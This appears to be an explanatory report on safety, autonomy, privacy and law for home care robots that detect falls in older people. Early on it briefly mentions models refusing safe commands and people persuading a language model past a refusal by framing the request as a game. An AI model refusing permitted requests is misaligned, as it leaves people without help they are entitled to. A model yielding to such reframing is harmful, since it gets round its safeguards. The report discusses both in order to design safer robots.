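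*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots once they are in use, lists a separate safety evaluation for one recent robot model, Gemini Robotics 2, dated 29 July 2026. To judge a model for home use, a buyer would need to know how often it accepts unsafe commands, makes unsafe plans from safe commands, and refuses safe commands. The third measure is needed because a model that refused every command would score perfectly on the first two, but it could delay help in an emergency by refusing to let an ambulance crew in.

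A model that refuses all 300 unsafe commands in a test could still have a true acceptance rate as high as about 1 per cent. Suppose a household gives its robot 20 commands a day and one in a thousand is unsafe. The robot would receive about seven unsafe commands a year and, at a 1 per cent acceptance rate, obey one roughly every 14 years. Across 1,000 such homes, robots would obey about 73 unsafe commands a year. People also rephrase requests that the robot refuses, so the model may have several chances to make a mistake on the same unsafe request.

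The envelope is a good defence against unsafe commands because it does not depend on the conversation. People can sometimes persuade a language model to do something it has just refused, for example by presenting the request as a game. But if the front door opens only when the call centre sends a coded command, the model cannot open it, however the request is worded.

Unsafe plans are harder to block than single unsafe actions, because each step may be permitted on its own. A robot might be allowed to carry a blanket, put things down in the kitchen and leave the stove on, but doing all three can start a fire. Designers can forbid the combinations they think of, for instance by banning the robot from putting anything within a metre of a hot stove. They will not think of every dangerous combination, so a robot that uses a language model should be limited to a short list of permitted actions.

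### Stopping the robot

The main international safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines a protective stop as an interruption that brings motion to an orderly end to prevent harm. It calls the area in which a person's presence triggers such a stop the "protective stop space". A wider "safeguarded space", where the robot slows down or changes course, can surround this area. In the kitchen example, the half-metre circle around the woman is the protective stop space, and the area where the formula limits the robot's speed is the safeguarded space.

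Machine-safety standards distinguish three ways of stopping. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once, and a category 1 stop brakes first and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brakes but leaves the power on, so the machine can hold its position. Any of the three may suit a small wheeled robot. An arm holding something needs either a category 2 stop or a mechanical brake, because otherwise it may drop its load when the power is cut.

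A request to stop a robot may reach its motors late or not at all. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) analyses a robot that assists with breast X-rays. Its speech recognition could miss the word "stop", a touch on the screen might not register, and overloaded software could pass the request on too late. The paper recommends regular automatic tests of the stop controls and three ways to stop the robot: a voice command, an on-screen control and a manual control. At least one of the three should meet safety standards, work independently of the user interface and have a fixed maximum response time.

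The robot dog built by Meng and colleagues has physical buttons for "help" and "okay", but the older person has to speak to stop it moving. Someone whose speech is slurred after a stroke might not manage that. A stop button on the robot would be useful to a visitor, and one on a pendant would be easier for someone who has fallen to reach.

How a robot restarts needs as much thought as how it stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a factory robot that stops if anyone crosses a light beam around its workspace or presses the emergency stop. It restarts only after an operator has dealt with the cause and confirmed this on a control panel. That makes sense in a factory, where an operator is close by. In a home, a cat could cross the beam and stop the robot at two in the morning, and if the resident fell an hour later, nobody would be there to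 reset it.

A home robot could pause for a passing obstacle and start moving again slowly once its path has been clear for a few seconds. It could need a manual reset only after a fault or a press of the stop button. A remote operator could then reset it after looking through its camera, if whoever pressed the button doesn't object.

The factory robot also uses a laser scanner to avoid obstacles, but its developers leave the scanner out of their safety case because they have not established how reliable or independent it is. Buyers of a home robot should ask whether its maker has established this for the robot's obstacle avoidance, because the maker may not be prepared to rely on a feature for safety even if it works well in a demonstration.

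### When standing still does harm

When a fail-safe machine has a fault, it enters a state that does no harm. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* points out that shutting down can be dangerous in the wrong situation. Engineers often assume that the safe state is standstill, but the right response depends on what the robot is doing when the fault occurs.

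| What the robot is doing | What a sudden shutdown could cause | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Driving through an empty room | Very little | Brake and stand still |
| Supporting a woman as she gets up | She loses her support and falls | Hold steady, lower her to a seat, then let go |
| Standing in a doorway | The ambulance crew can't get in | Release the wheels so that someone can push it aside |
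| Walking on two legs beside her | It collapses on her | Keep its balance, or step back and crouch |
| Serving as her only alarm | Nobody learns that she has fallen | Stop moving but keep the alarm on |

*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) examines a robot that helps patients stand up. It rates a fall caused by the robot unbalancing the patient as severe. It also considers a case in which the robot wrongly detects a low battery and does not start, leaving the patient confused but unharmed. The same error halfway through the movement could make her fall. Before taking any of her weight, the robot should therefore confirm that it has enough charge to finish the movement and to lower her again if something goes wrong.

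Taking away a robot's authority to act is different from physically stopping it. If a robot begins to behave oddly while holding someone, a remote service could block it from starting anything new but let it finish lowering the person into a chair. The service could then disable the robot's functions one at a time, first the arm and then the wheels, until only the alarm is left.

Humanoids make the problem worse because they need power to stay upright. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* defines the safe state as standing still in balance, rather than losing power and collapsing. If the robot loses its safety connection, it stands still. But balance depends on a working battery, motors and control software, so a fault in any of these could leave the robot without a safe state.

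According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) ("Making safety standards for humanoids: work on an ISO standard gets under way"), ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for two-legged, four-legged and other robots that can fall over when they lose power. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and publication is planned for about May 2028. The standard is for industrial robots, however, so it will not directly settle how a humanoid should fail beside an older person at home. For now, a robot that works near frail people should have a wide, heavy base that keeps it upright when it is switched off.

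### Keeping the alarm working

A robot's wheels and arms should stop after a fault, but its alarm should be fail-operational, which means that it keeps working. If a robot stops driving because it detects a problem with its steering, being able to call for help matters even more.

Meng and colleagues apply this separation to their stop command, which freezes the robot dog's body but leaves the warning light, alerts and spoken warning running. They showed the command working in recorded demonstrations but did not include it in the 105 automated trials, and they list dedicated tests as future work.

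The separation handles deliberate stops better than breakdowns. The vision, speech and decision software all run on one laptop without needing the internet, so the system could still detect a fall if the broadband failed. But if the laptop crashed, the detection, the safety check and the alerts would all fail. A product should put the alarm on its own small computer, with its own battery and mobile connection, so that it can still send an alert if the main computer crashes.

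The robot should keep some battery power in reserve for its alarm. Suppose it stops driving when 25 watt-hours remain. An alarm unit that draws 2.5 watts can run on that for ten hours, long enough to last the night, while motors that draw 40 watts would use it up in less than 40 minutes. The robot should also report a power cut to its contacts while it still can. One man in the Cambridge study had a pendant that did not work after a power cut, and a warning would have given somebody the chance to check on him.

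A second connection helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Suppose home broadband and the mobile network are each down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures were unrelated, both would be down together for less than an hour a year. But if local power cuts disable both for another ten hours, the robot is cut off for about 11 hours a year, nearly all of it because of the power cuts. A battery for the router would help more than a third connection. A loud siren is a useful last resort, since a neighbour may hear it when every network is down.

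If water gets into the robot or somebody unplugs it, it may be unable to report the failure. The remote service then has to notice that it has lost contact. The analysis of the robot that helps patients stand recommends a regular "heartbeat", a short message sent over the network to the staff's control panel to show that the robot is still working. A home robot could send one to its call centre every minute.

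The call centre then has to decide how long to wait before responding when a robot goes silent. If 1,000 homes each lose their connection for more than five minutes once a month, a five-minute wait would produce about 33 calls a day, on top of the 47 alerts a day in the earlier staffing example. Most would be harmless, and waiting half an hour would avoid many of them, but it would also delay the response when a robot fails just before its owner falls.

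The robot can tell the call centre whenever it begins a safety check and give the deadline for an answer. If no all-clear arrives by then, the call centre treats the silence as an alert, even if the robot has broken down in the meantime. When no check is under way, the centre can still wait half an hour before reacting to a missing heartbeat signal from the robot. However, the call centre learns about every check, including those set off by a nap on the sofa, so the messages should contain no pictures.

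The robot's heartbeat message should confirm that the camera has delivered a recent, usable picture, that the microphone can pick up a test tone from the robot's own speaker, and that the decision software is running. Without these checks, the modem can go on sending "all well" while a tea towel covers the camera.

Remote operation needs a similar signal in the other direction. A robot that has stopped because it lost contact with its operator should not resume the errand it was running before the operator took over, because the operator may have had a good reason to interrupt it.

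### What does ISO 13482 require?

ISO 13482 covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants that fetch things or exchange information, physical assistants that support a person's movements, and carriers that transport people. *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from Britain's national standards body, BSI, explains that makers follow the standard voluntarily, separately from any legal requirements they must meet.

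The standard requires makers to look for hazards in each design, paying particular attention to the uncertainty of the robot's own decisions and the harm that wrong ones could do. They must also consider differences in users' knowledge, experience and physical condition. BSI says the aim is to make wrong decisions less likely and to limit any injury they cause. For example, a robot that carries people should check that its passenger is properly seated before it sets off, and stop only where she can get off safely. BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods* describes a companion report that includes methods for testing how reliable a robot's decisions are.

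BSI's examples concern harm that robots do while carrying out their tasks. They give little guidance on a robot that drives perfectly but fails to recognise a stroke. A robot could meet every limit on speed and force and still have a poor alarm, so a certificate of compliance gives a family no reason to trust its emergency detection unless the maker has tested that too.

The standard also defines three operating modes. In autonomous mode, the robot does its job without direct human intervention. In manual mode, a person controls it, remotely if necessary. In semi-autonomous mode, they share control; for example, a person chooses the path and the robot corrects it to avoid a collision. A robot can use all three modes within a few minutes in an emergency. It drives to the woman by itself, the operator steers it around the table while it avoids the chairs, and the operator then takes full control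 of the arm. *Physical AI* lists failed handovers of control as a hazard. A light or spoken message could let everyone in the room know who is in control.

When ISO published the 2014 edition, there were no complete, internationally recognised data on how hard an impact must be to cause pain or injury. ISO suggested that later editions might give fuller figures for groups such as older people. Without those figures, a maker has to justify its own force limits, and a limit based on healthy adults could be too high for an 84-year-old woman with brittle bones.

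ISO 13482 does not apply to robots that are medical devices, though ISO notes that its safety principles may still be useful for them. A robot that carries a water bottle and phones the daughter could fall within the standard. If its maker adds a function that adjusts insulin or gives glucagon, compliance with ISO 13482 is no evidence that the medical function is safe. Makers would do better to keep such functions in a separate device, like the pump the man with diabetes already uses, so that a change to the robot's software can't alter his treatment.

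ISO confirmed the 2014 edition of the standard in 2020 and marked it for revision in July 2021. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft of the second edition, covers service robots at work as well as in the home. It no longer covers robots that carry people, and it still excludes medical devices. The draft keeps a section on autonomous decisions and adds one on moving a robot in an emergency.

ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025. The draft, *Robotics*, was still in the approval phase in June 2026, and on 3 August the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute still listed the 2014 edition as published and the second edition as a project. The delay matters for robots that can be operated remotely, because a hacker who took over such a robot could watch its owner through the camera or silence her alarm. The draft adds requirements on cyber security and data protection, while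 the 2014 edition has no section on either.

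## What do older people and carers want, and may help be refused?

Even a maker that follows every safety standard must decide whether its robot should obey a woman on the floor who tells it not to call anyone. Researchers have asked older people, relatives and staff questions like this. Few of those asked had lived with a robot, so most of the answers are about one they had to imagine or had seen only briefly.

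### What people ask for

In the Korean survey mentioned earlier, older people wanted help with emergencies and safety more than anything else. According to The Korea Daily, the most popular item, at 32.7 per cent, was a safety check while they bathed or used the toilet. Their most common worry was that the robot would be hard to use (41.3 per cent), followed by a robot touching their body (31.7 per cent) and fewer people coming to see them (29.8 per cent). Among 115 nursing-home workers, demand was highest for help with moving residents, which they also rated their heaviest work. A robot built to meet that demand would often have to touch residents, which worried nearly a third of the older people.

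*It Is Always on Your Mind* (Williams, Victor and McCrindle, 2013) describes nine focus groups in south-east England, where 47 older people and carers saw a mock-up of a wrist-worn fall detector. They liked that it would call for help without anyone pressing a button, and one participant explained that people with Parkinson's disease often freeze when they fall. But Williams and colleagues also cite research suggesting that some people avoid fall detectors because they can't control whether an alert goes out.

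Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture, wanted the furniture to say where it would move and why, and to get their confirmation before moving. They welcomed unprompted help with routine tasks such as taking medicine, or when their hands were full, but otherwise preferred to ask for help. In *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025), participants accepted that any robot would sometimes fail, and four of them wanted it to fail safely, for example by calling for help.

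*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) examines a planned robot that would remind nursing-home residents of a therapy session and walk them to it. The study used interviews and two focus groups, with five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders taking part. In the interviews, people chose from 14 cards the three values that mattered most for each of the robot's tasks. Residents in one focus group also saw a real robot demonstrate how it might behave.

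If a resident refused to go to therapy, every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade her first. One therapist said staff always try at least twice. But all the groups agreed that if she still refused, her decision should stand, even though the session was meant to do her good.

Residents and carers disagreed, however, about the walk back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, and one of them did not want to burden the robot. Carers worried about accidents. One said that some residents cannot judge the danger and that staff might be unable to find them afterwards, so "In this case, safety comes first." Letting residents refuse therapy is compatible with putting safety first on the walk back if the decision depends on how bad the result could be and whether anyone can put it right. A resident who misses therapy can go another day, but a broken hip can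 permanently change where she lives.

*Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) reports interviews with 14 family carers, professional carers and practitioners, but none with people who have dementia. Twelve were open to a robot's help if it supported the person instead of correcting them. For example, the robot could tell someone who gets up at three in the morning that it is still dark outside. Carers often left a mistaken belief alone because correcting it could make the person angry or overwhelmed. Akinrintoyo and Salomons therefore recommend selective intervention, in which the robot reassures, distracts or does nothing, depending on the likely effect.

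Ten of the 14 participants wanted the robot to bring in a carer when there was a safety risk or it was unsure. One family carer preferred a phone call because it suggests urgency. Participants tolerated the robot doing nothing when someone was confused, but that tolerance does not carry over to a collapse. A man who thinks it is five years ago may be content, but he still needs someone to come if he is lying on the floor.

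### Why put the older person's choice first?

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, give the fullest argument for letting the older person decide. They argue that older people should have the same freedom as other adults unless someone can point to a relevant difference. A middle-aged man who depends on his daughter for meals and laundry still chooses his own friends and takes his own risks. Being frail or forgetful isn't enough to treat an older man differently, because younger people who are frail or forgetful keep the right to make their own mistakes.

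The argument applies only to people with capacity. A person has capacity for a decision if she can understand the relevant facts, remember them long enough to weigh them, and communicate a choice. Capacity can change within a day. It can also differ between decisions, so a woman might be able to choose her lunch but not judge the risk of spending a night on the floor.

Sorell and Draper list six values for a home robot: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these values conflict, autonomy should normally come first. A woman who would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame may go without one, and she should be able to switch off the robot's reminders about it. The robot should not normally report on her or let anyone in without her permission. If the bath overflows, the robot can turn off the water, but it should then ask her what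 to do next. It should ask an outsider only if she is incapacitated. She may also decide whether a fall counts as an emergency.

They think an older person's autonomy should take priority over preventing minor harm, or harm she can tolerate and survive, but not always over preventing major harm. A fall that is minor at 45 may be major at 90. They still want a high threshold for overriding her choices, because otherwise almost any choice she makes could count as too dangerous. They also accept that a robot should sometimes report a fall against her wishes.

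Their most extreme example is a person who orders a robot to drop them off a balcony. The robot should refuse, they argue, because it normally can't tell whether the person is competent to make that request. It normally can't tell whether someone who says "don't call anyone" is competent either, especially after a blow to the head. The difference is the harm from wrongly obeying, which is certain death in the first case and perhaps a few uncomfortable hours in the second.

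### Louis doesn't want his family to know

Draper and Sorell later tested their ranking on potential users. Their 2016 paper, *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, reports on 21 focus groups with 123 older people, family carers and paid carers in Britain, France and the Netherlands. The groups discussed invented stories about people living with a Care-O-bot, a wheeled robot with an arm.

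In one story, Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but after a recent fall he couldn't, and he lay in the cold for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law took turns staying with him while he recovered. They now want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, but Louis refuses because he doesn't want them rushing over each time.

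In most of the stories, participants gave the older person's wishes priority. But in Louis's story, the main view in every focus group was that the robot should call for help whatever he wanted. Participants usually suggested giving him time to get up first, but they did not agree on how long. One Dutch carer proposed calling after he had been in the same spot for ten minutes. They would let him choose whom the robot called and, within narrow limits, how soon, but not refuse a call altogether.

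Some participants found it strange that a robot carer could be present and do nothing, as if a person were standing idly by. That reaction may be better evidence of how people see robots than of Louis's rights, since few would expect a pendant on a bedside table to overrule him. Refusing help also looks unwise in the story because Louis has already come to harm by waiting. Participants might have sympathised with him more if he had got up safely 50 times. Draper and Sorell acknowledge that they wrote the stories to bring values into conflict, which almost certainly affected the answers.

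When life is at risk, there are better reasons than strangeness to override a refusal. The refusal may come from the injury or illness itself, as with the man whose low blood sugar made him tell the robot to go away. Death also ends every later choice, so protecting people's choices is some reason to keep them alive. An alert, unlike a treatment, also leaves the person free to send the responder away.

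An alert can also do harm. Some older people fear that a reported fall will lead to a move into a care home, and they may be right. If people learn that a robot ignores what they tell it, some will switch it off, and it will then miss falls for which they would have wanted help.

The family's interests count as well. Draper and Sorell argue that someone who relies on other people's goodwill has a reason not to add to their work needlessly. Calling the daughters-in-law after each of Louis's 50 or so falls a year would add more work than it saved. Giving him time to get up before calling would be better for him and for them.

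### "Don't call anyone"

Suppose the woman in the kitchen is awake and clear-headed, and says that she slipped, that nothing hurts and that she doesn't want anyone to come. Sorell and Draper's ranking supports leaving her alone, and the focus group participants would have given her a little time. The disagreement starts if she is still on the floor and refusing help an hour later.

After a fall, a robot can ask the person what happened and what she plans to do if she can't get up. Confused answers would be a warning, but the robot can't establish her capacity to refuse help this way, because someone with a head injury may manage a few sensible sentences. The robot dog built by Meng and colleagues doesn't try to assess capacity, and it ends its safety check when the person says "okay", however confused she is.

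If alerting does 5 units of harm when her refusal is sound and 50 units of good when it is unsound, then under the threshold formula given earlier, the robot should alert when the chance that her refusal is unsound exceeds 5/55, or about 9 per cent. If the harm is 50 units instead, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. People may therefore agree about the risk but disagree about whether the robot should alert, because they differ in how much they value her choice.

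If a woman has fallen and refuses help, a reasonable compromise is for the robot to accept her refusal for a period she agreed to before the fall, then ask again. It should call sooner if her speech becomes slurred or she stops answering. If she is still on the floor when the time runs out, the robot tells her that it is ringing the neighbour she chose, and lets her speak to them. The call overrides her wish that nobody should know, but she can still refuse help by telling the neighbour to stay at home. The neighbour can judge better than the robot whether she means it.

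If she has dementia, her refusal deserves less weight, though the diagnosis alone doesn't settle whether she has capacity. Sorell and Draper wrote about people with nearly complete cognitive functioning, so their argument gives little guidance here. Obeying her is also more dangerous, because people with severe cognitive impairment are much more likely to have a long lie. Unless someone has established that she can make this decision, the robot should call for help without waiting for her permission.

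Her refusal should still affect how the robot calls for help. The carers' experience suggests that arguing would only distress her, so the robot could say "Anna's on the phone for you" and put her daughter through. It should ring someone she knows before a stranger if that person is likely to answer. One professional carer told Akinrintoyo and Salomons that, to reduce stress, staff sometimes don't tell the truth. The robot should not go as far as promising to call nobody and then calling, because she may remember the broken promise the next time it asks her something.

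An unconscious woman can't refuse help, so the robot should call for it at once. This is compatible with respecting her autonomy, since most people would want someone to find them. The case is harder if a woman clearly says "don't call anyone" and passes out five minutes later. The robot should still call, because she was refusing help with a fall she expected to get up from, and her situation has changed.

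A written refusal of resuscitation likewise covers only treatment given if the person's heart stops. It does not rule out helping her if she is choking or lying on the floor with a broken hip. The robot should call for help and tell the ambulance crew where the document is, so that they can judge whether it applies. If robots ever become able to give chest compressions, they will need to check for such a refusal before starting.

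### Watching the bathroom

The Korean survey found that demand for safety checks was highest in the bathroom, where many people least want a camera. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study in which Kim and colleagues asked medical staff and carers about an older person who wants a robot to stop filming in the bathroom, where it monitors for falls. Medical staff were more concerned with dignity and with respecting the request immediately, while carers thought they needed the observation to do their job. The answers led to software that analyses the person's joint movements without storing the camera data.

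It helps if a camera stores no pictures, but an older woman still has to trust it while she undresses. The robot dog's software also keeps no images or sound, but it logs the signs it detects, its decisions and the user's commands so that people can check why it acted. In a home, that log could show when she naps and how often she says she feels dizzy, so she should have a say in who reads it.

Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, suggest a compromise for someone who tells a robot not to follow them into the bathroom. The robot waits outside, but goes in to check for an emergency if the visit lasts more than, say, one standard deviation (a measure of how much the length of visits varies) longer than usual.

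That limit is too short. If the lengths of her visits follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of them will run past the limit, so at six visits a day the robot would walk in on her about once a day.

| Limit above her usual time | Visits that exceed it | How often, at six visits a day |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 16% | About once a day |
| Two standard deviations | 2.3% | About once a week |
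| Three standard deviations | 0.13% | About once every four months |

Real visits vary less regularly, and some will be much longer than usual for ordinary reasons. A longer limit also delays help if she has fallen. It would be better to keep a short limit but have the robot call through the door first, then go in or send someone only if she doesn't answer.

Privacy also depends on who receives the information. Participants in the focus groups were fairly relaxed about health professionals seeing what the robot recorded, but less happy about relatives seeing it. One older participant thought Louis's daughters-in-law should hear about falls he didn't get up from, and nothing more personal. An alert can likewise be limited to the fact that he has fallen and can't get up, without his blood pressure or a week of video.

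### Agreeing in advance

Many of these conflicts are easier to settle before the robot arrives. Focus-group participants often assumed that the person in the story had already accepted certain rules. As one older participant put it, "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house." An agreement for the woman in the kitchen might look like this:

| Question | Her answer | Why she should settle it beforehand |
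|---|---|---|
| Whom does the robot call? | Her neighbour, then her daughter, then the call centre | She may accept help from one person and not another |
| How soon? | After one minute if she doesn't answer; after 20 if she says she is fine but stays down | She may be unable to judge the time from the floor |
| May it unlock the door? | Yes, once an operator confirms that the responder is outside | The crew might otherwise break the door down |
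| What may it send? | A picture to the call centre, words only to the neighbour | She may be undressed |
| May it enter the bathroom? | Only if she fails to answer twice | A closed door may mean privacy or a fall |
| Which treatments does she refuse? | Resuscitation; the signed form is in the hall drawer | She can't explain this if she is unconscious |
| May she pause the monitoring? | Yes, for up to two hours, after which it restarts | She might forget to switch it back on |

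The times are examples, and she should choose hers with someone who knows her health. Twenty minutes may suit a woman who often gets up by herself, but it is too long for someone who takes blood thinners and may have hit her head.

A person's signature is weak evidence of consent if she had no real choice. One British carer in the focus groups would have told Louis that staff couldn't keep supporting him at home unless he accepted the alerts. Draper and Sorell recommend a face-to-face discussion of what the robot can do, which functions the person wants and which she may refuse. They also suggest a trial period with the robot, and perhaps one without it, so she can compare the two. Someone in the early stages of dementia should have this discussion soon, while she can still take part.

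An older person should be able to change the agreement whenever she has capacity. This is harder during an emergency, when she may want to cancel the rule she made for that situation. If she agreed to this limit beforehand, the robot could let her extend the delay once but not cancel the final call. The next day, she could remove that limit after talking to someone who checks that she understands the risk and that nobody has pressured her.

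That check matters because, as Draper and Sorell warn, a carer could make an older person switch the monitoring off to hide poor care. The robot should record every change and who made it, and notify a second person the woman trusts. Her daughter should not be able to add herself to the call list or turn on the bathroom camera just because she set up the app. If the woman loses capacity, her last choices should stand until someone with the authority to decide for her reviews them, taking account of what she had wanted. A bad fall or a new diagnosis is a good reason to review them sooner.

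### Trusting the robot too much

People may also follow a robot when they shouldn't. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had each participant do an ordinary task with a robot, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier.

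In further trials, people stopped following the robot only after seeing it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some still followed its directions, in a few cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* notes that the participants were young university students, who may have guessed that they were in no danger or followed the robot to be polite. Older people at home might behave differently, but if they don't, a woman with a broken hip may sit up because the robot tells her to, even if it hurts.

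The experiment suggests that seeing a robot make mistakes on an ordinary day may not make people more cautious in an emergency. A daughter has even less information for judging the robot, because she gets no message whether it has missed a fall or has nothing to report. The experiment did not test whether relatives visit less once a robot is in the house.

The next table shows how much longer a woman who falls and can't call for help could wait if she had fewer visits. It assumes that falls happen at random times, that visits are evenly spaced, and that help arrives 15 minutes after any fall the robot detects.

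| Arrangement | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Daily visit, no robot | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Two visits a week, robot detects 90% of falls | 4.4 hours | 84 hours |
| Two visits a week, robot detects 70% of falls | 12.8 hours | 84 hours |
| Two visits a week and a daily phone call, robot detects 90% of falls | 1.4 hours | 24 hours |

With a good fall detector, the average wait for help gets shorter even though the daughter visits less often. But the longest wait grows from one day to three and a half, which is long enough to be fatal. If the robot misses more than about 28 per cent of falls, the average wait grows too, and several of the detectors described earlier missed more than that. A daily phone call removes most of the danger, as long as the daughter visits or sends someone when nobody answers.

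In Eindhoven University of Technology's *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home*, the philosopher Lambèr Royakkers points out that people have less human contact when carers keep in touch only remotely. He adds that one person may treasure a single visit a day while another prefers a robot at the bedside, so each should be able to choose. A family could include visits in the same agreement that covers the robot's alerts.

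## What does the law allow, and who is liable?

The woman in the kitchen and her family can agree on whom the robot calls, but their agreement can't make an unapproved medical function legal, and it doesn't settle who pays if the robot injures her. Legality and liability both depend largely on the robot's intended purpose, which is what the maker says it is for in its instructions, labels and advertising. Two robots with the same motors and cameras can therefore come under different rules.

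Suppose a company sells the robot in three versions. The reporting version alerts a responder that someone is on the floor. The assessing version also estimates how urgent the case is, for instance by warning the call centre of a likely stroke. The treating version can lift the person, give them glucagon or perform chest compressions.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers products, including software, that the maker intends for diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease or injury. The reporting version probably falls outside it if the maker claims only that the robot alerts relatives when someone is on the floor. If the maker advertises the same robot for monitoring people with epilepsy, it becomes a medical device.

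The assessing version is almost certainly a medical device. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software can be a medical device even if it never acts on the body, in a case about a program that checks prescriptions for interactions and excessive doses. Devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with the strictest rules for class III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa and moves up if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as a missed stroke can. An outside assessor has to approve any device in class IIa or above before it is sold.

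The medical device class of a robot that treats people depends on how much it decides by itself. A hoist that a carer controls is usually in class I, where makers certify their own devices. Automated defibrillators are in class III because they treat people based on their own diagnosis. A robot that recognised a cardiac arrest and started compressions would probably be in class III too.

The AI Act also requires makers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight, among other things. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, and the product needs an outside assessment under certain EU laws. These include medical device law, so the assessing version qualifies, as does a treating version in class IIa or above. The Act's Annex III also lists uses that are normally high-risk whatever the product, including sorting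 emergency calls and emergency patient triage. The assessing version may count as triage. The reporting version is probably outside the list because it places calls rather than sorting them.

To avoid these duties, a maker might describe a fall alarm as a convenience. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience, but it counts AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health. A broken fall alarm could leave someone on the floor all night. The maker could reply that a safety component has to perform a safety function for the product, and that the alarm guards against accidents the robot didn't cause. Even if that argument failed, the robot would be high-risk by this route only if it needed an outside assessment.

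The EU's Machinery Regulation is the simplest of the three laws to apply because it covers moving machines whether or not they have a medical purpose, so all three versions would normally have to meet it. It excludes some household appliances, so a robot vacuum cleaner with a fall alarm, like Smart Companion, may come under other product rules. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the regulation addresses new risks from AI and autonomous mobile machines.

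Since the July amendment, machinery no longer has to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Medical devices must still meet the duties directly, so the amendment does little to ease the requirements for robots that assess or treat people.

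### Which rules apply in December 2026?

Several of these rules will not yet apply at the end of 2026.

| Rule | Date of application | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | 26 May 2021 | Applies |
| New product liability rules | Countries must adopt them by 9 December 2026 | Cover products sold after that date; the old rules cover earlier ones |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | The 2006 directive still applies |
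| AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Do not apply yet |
| AI Act, high-risk products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Do not apply yet |
| AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 | Do not apply yet |

The machinery date comes from a Northern Ireland Assembly document, and the liability deadline from EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

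Some robots will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A company that launched its assessing version in November 2027 could therefore still be selling it, unchanged, in 2031. However, systems intended for public authorities, such as a council's home-care service, must comply by 2 August 2030. Medical device law applies throughout.

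The missing standards also leave makers unsure how much testing is enough. In May, before the amendment passed, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised machinery makers to assess risks against current technical standards for now, and to also consider the latest science if they want to limit their liability.

### Rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from a product's intended purpose. Under its *General Wellness* (2026), a non-binding policy dated 6 January, the FDA's device centre doesn't intend to examine low-risk products for purposes such as fitness, sleep or stress management. The list doesn't include detecting accidents, so even a robot that only reports them fits the policy poorly.

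The assessing version would fall outside the wellness policy in any case, because the policy excludes products whose alerts recommend or require specific clinical action. A wellness product may suggest that seeing a professional could help, but it may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal. The alert "She may have had a stroke, send an ambulance" would break both conditions, because it recommends a specific clinical action and names a disease.

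A robot that only calls for help has a better chance of avoiding the FDA's device rules under a separate policy on medical software. According to an archived U.S. government page from 2022, the FDA does not enforce those rules against apps that let a patient or caregiver alert first responders. FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* explains that makers of such software don't have to apply for review or register it. But in those apps a person decides to send the alert. The policy doesn't clearly cover a robot that decides for itself, so its maker would be wise to ask the FDA.

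Whether the assessing version is regulated also depends on how it reaches its judgement. The same archived list includes software that takes someone through a questionnaire about symptoms and recommends a type of health-care facility. By contrast, the FDA software policy of September 2022 treats software as a regulated device if it analyses a patient's medical information to detect something like a stroke and alerts a health professional. A robot that asks the woman about her symptoms and suggests a hospital might therefore avoid regulation, while one that recognises her drooping face on camera would need to meet the device rules, even though it could help someone who can't speak.

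Congress also exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the first of the exemption's four tests, which excludes software that analyses medical images or certain signals and patterns. The training organisation CITI Program says that decision software for patients and caregivers is generally a device. The assessing version would have trouble qualifying for the exemption on both points if it used sensor readings to advise a daughter.

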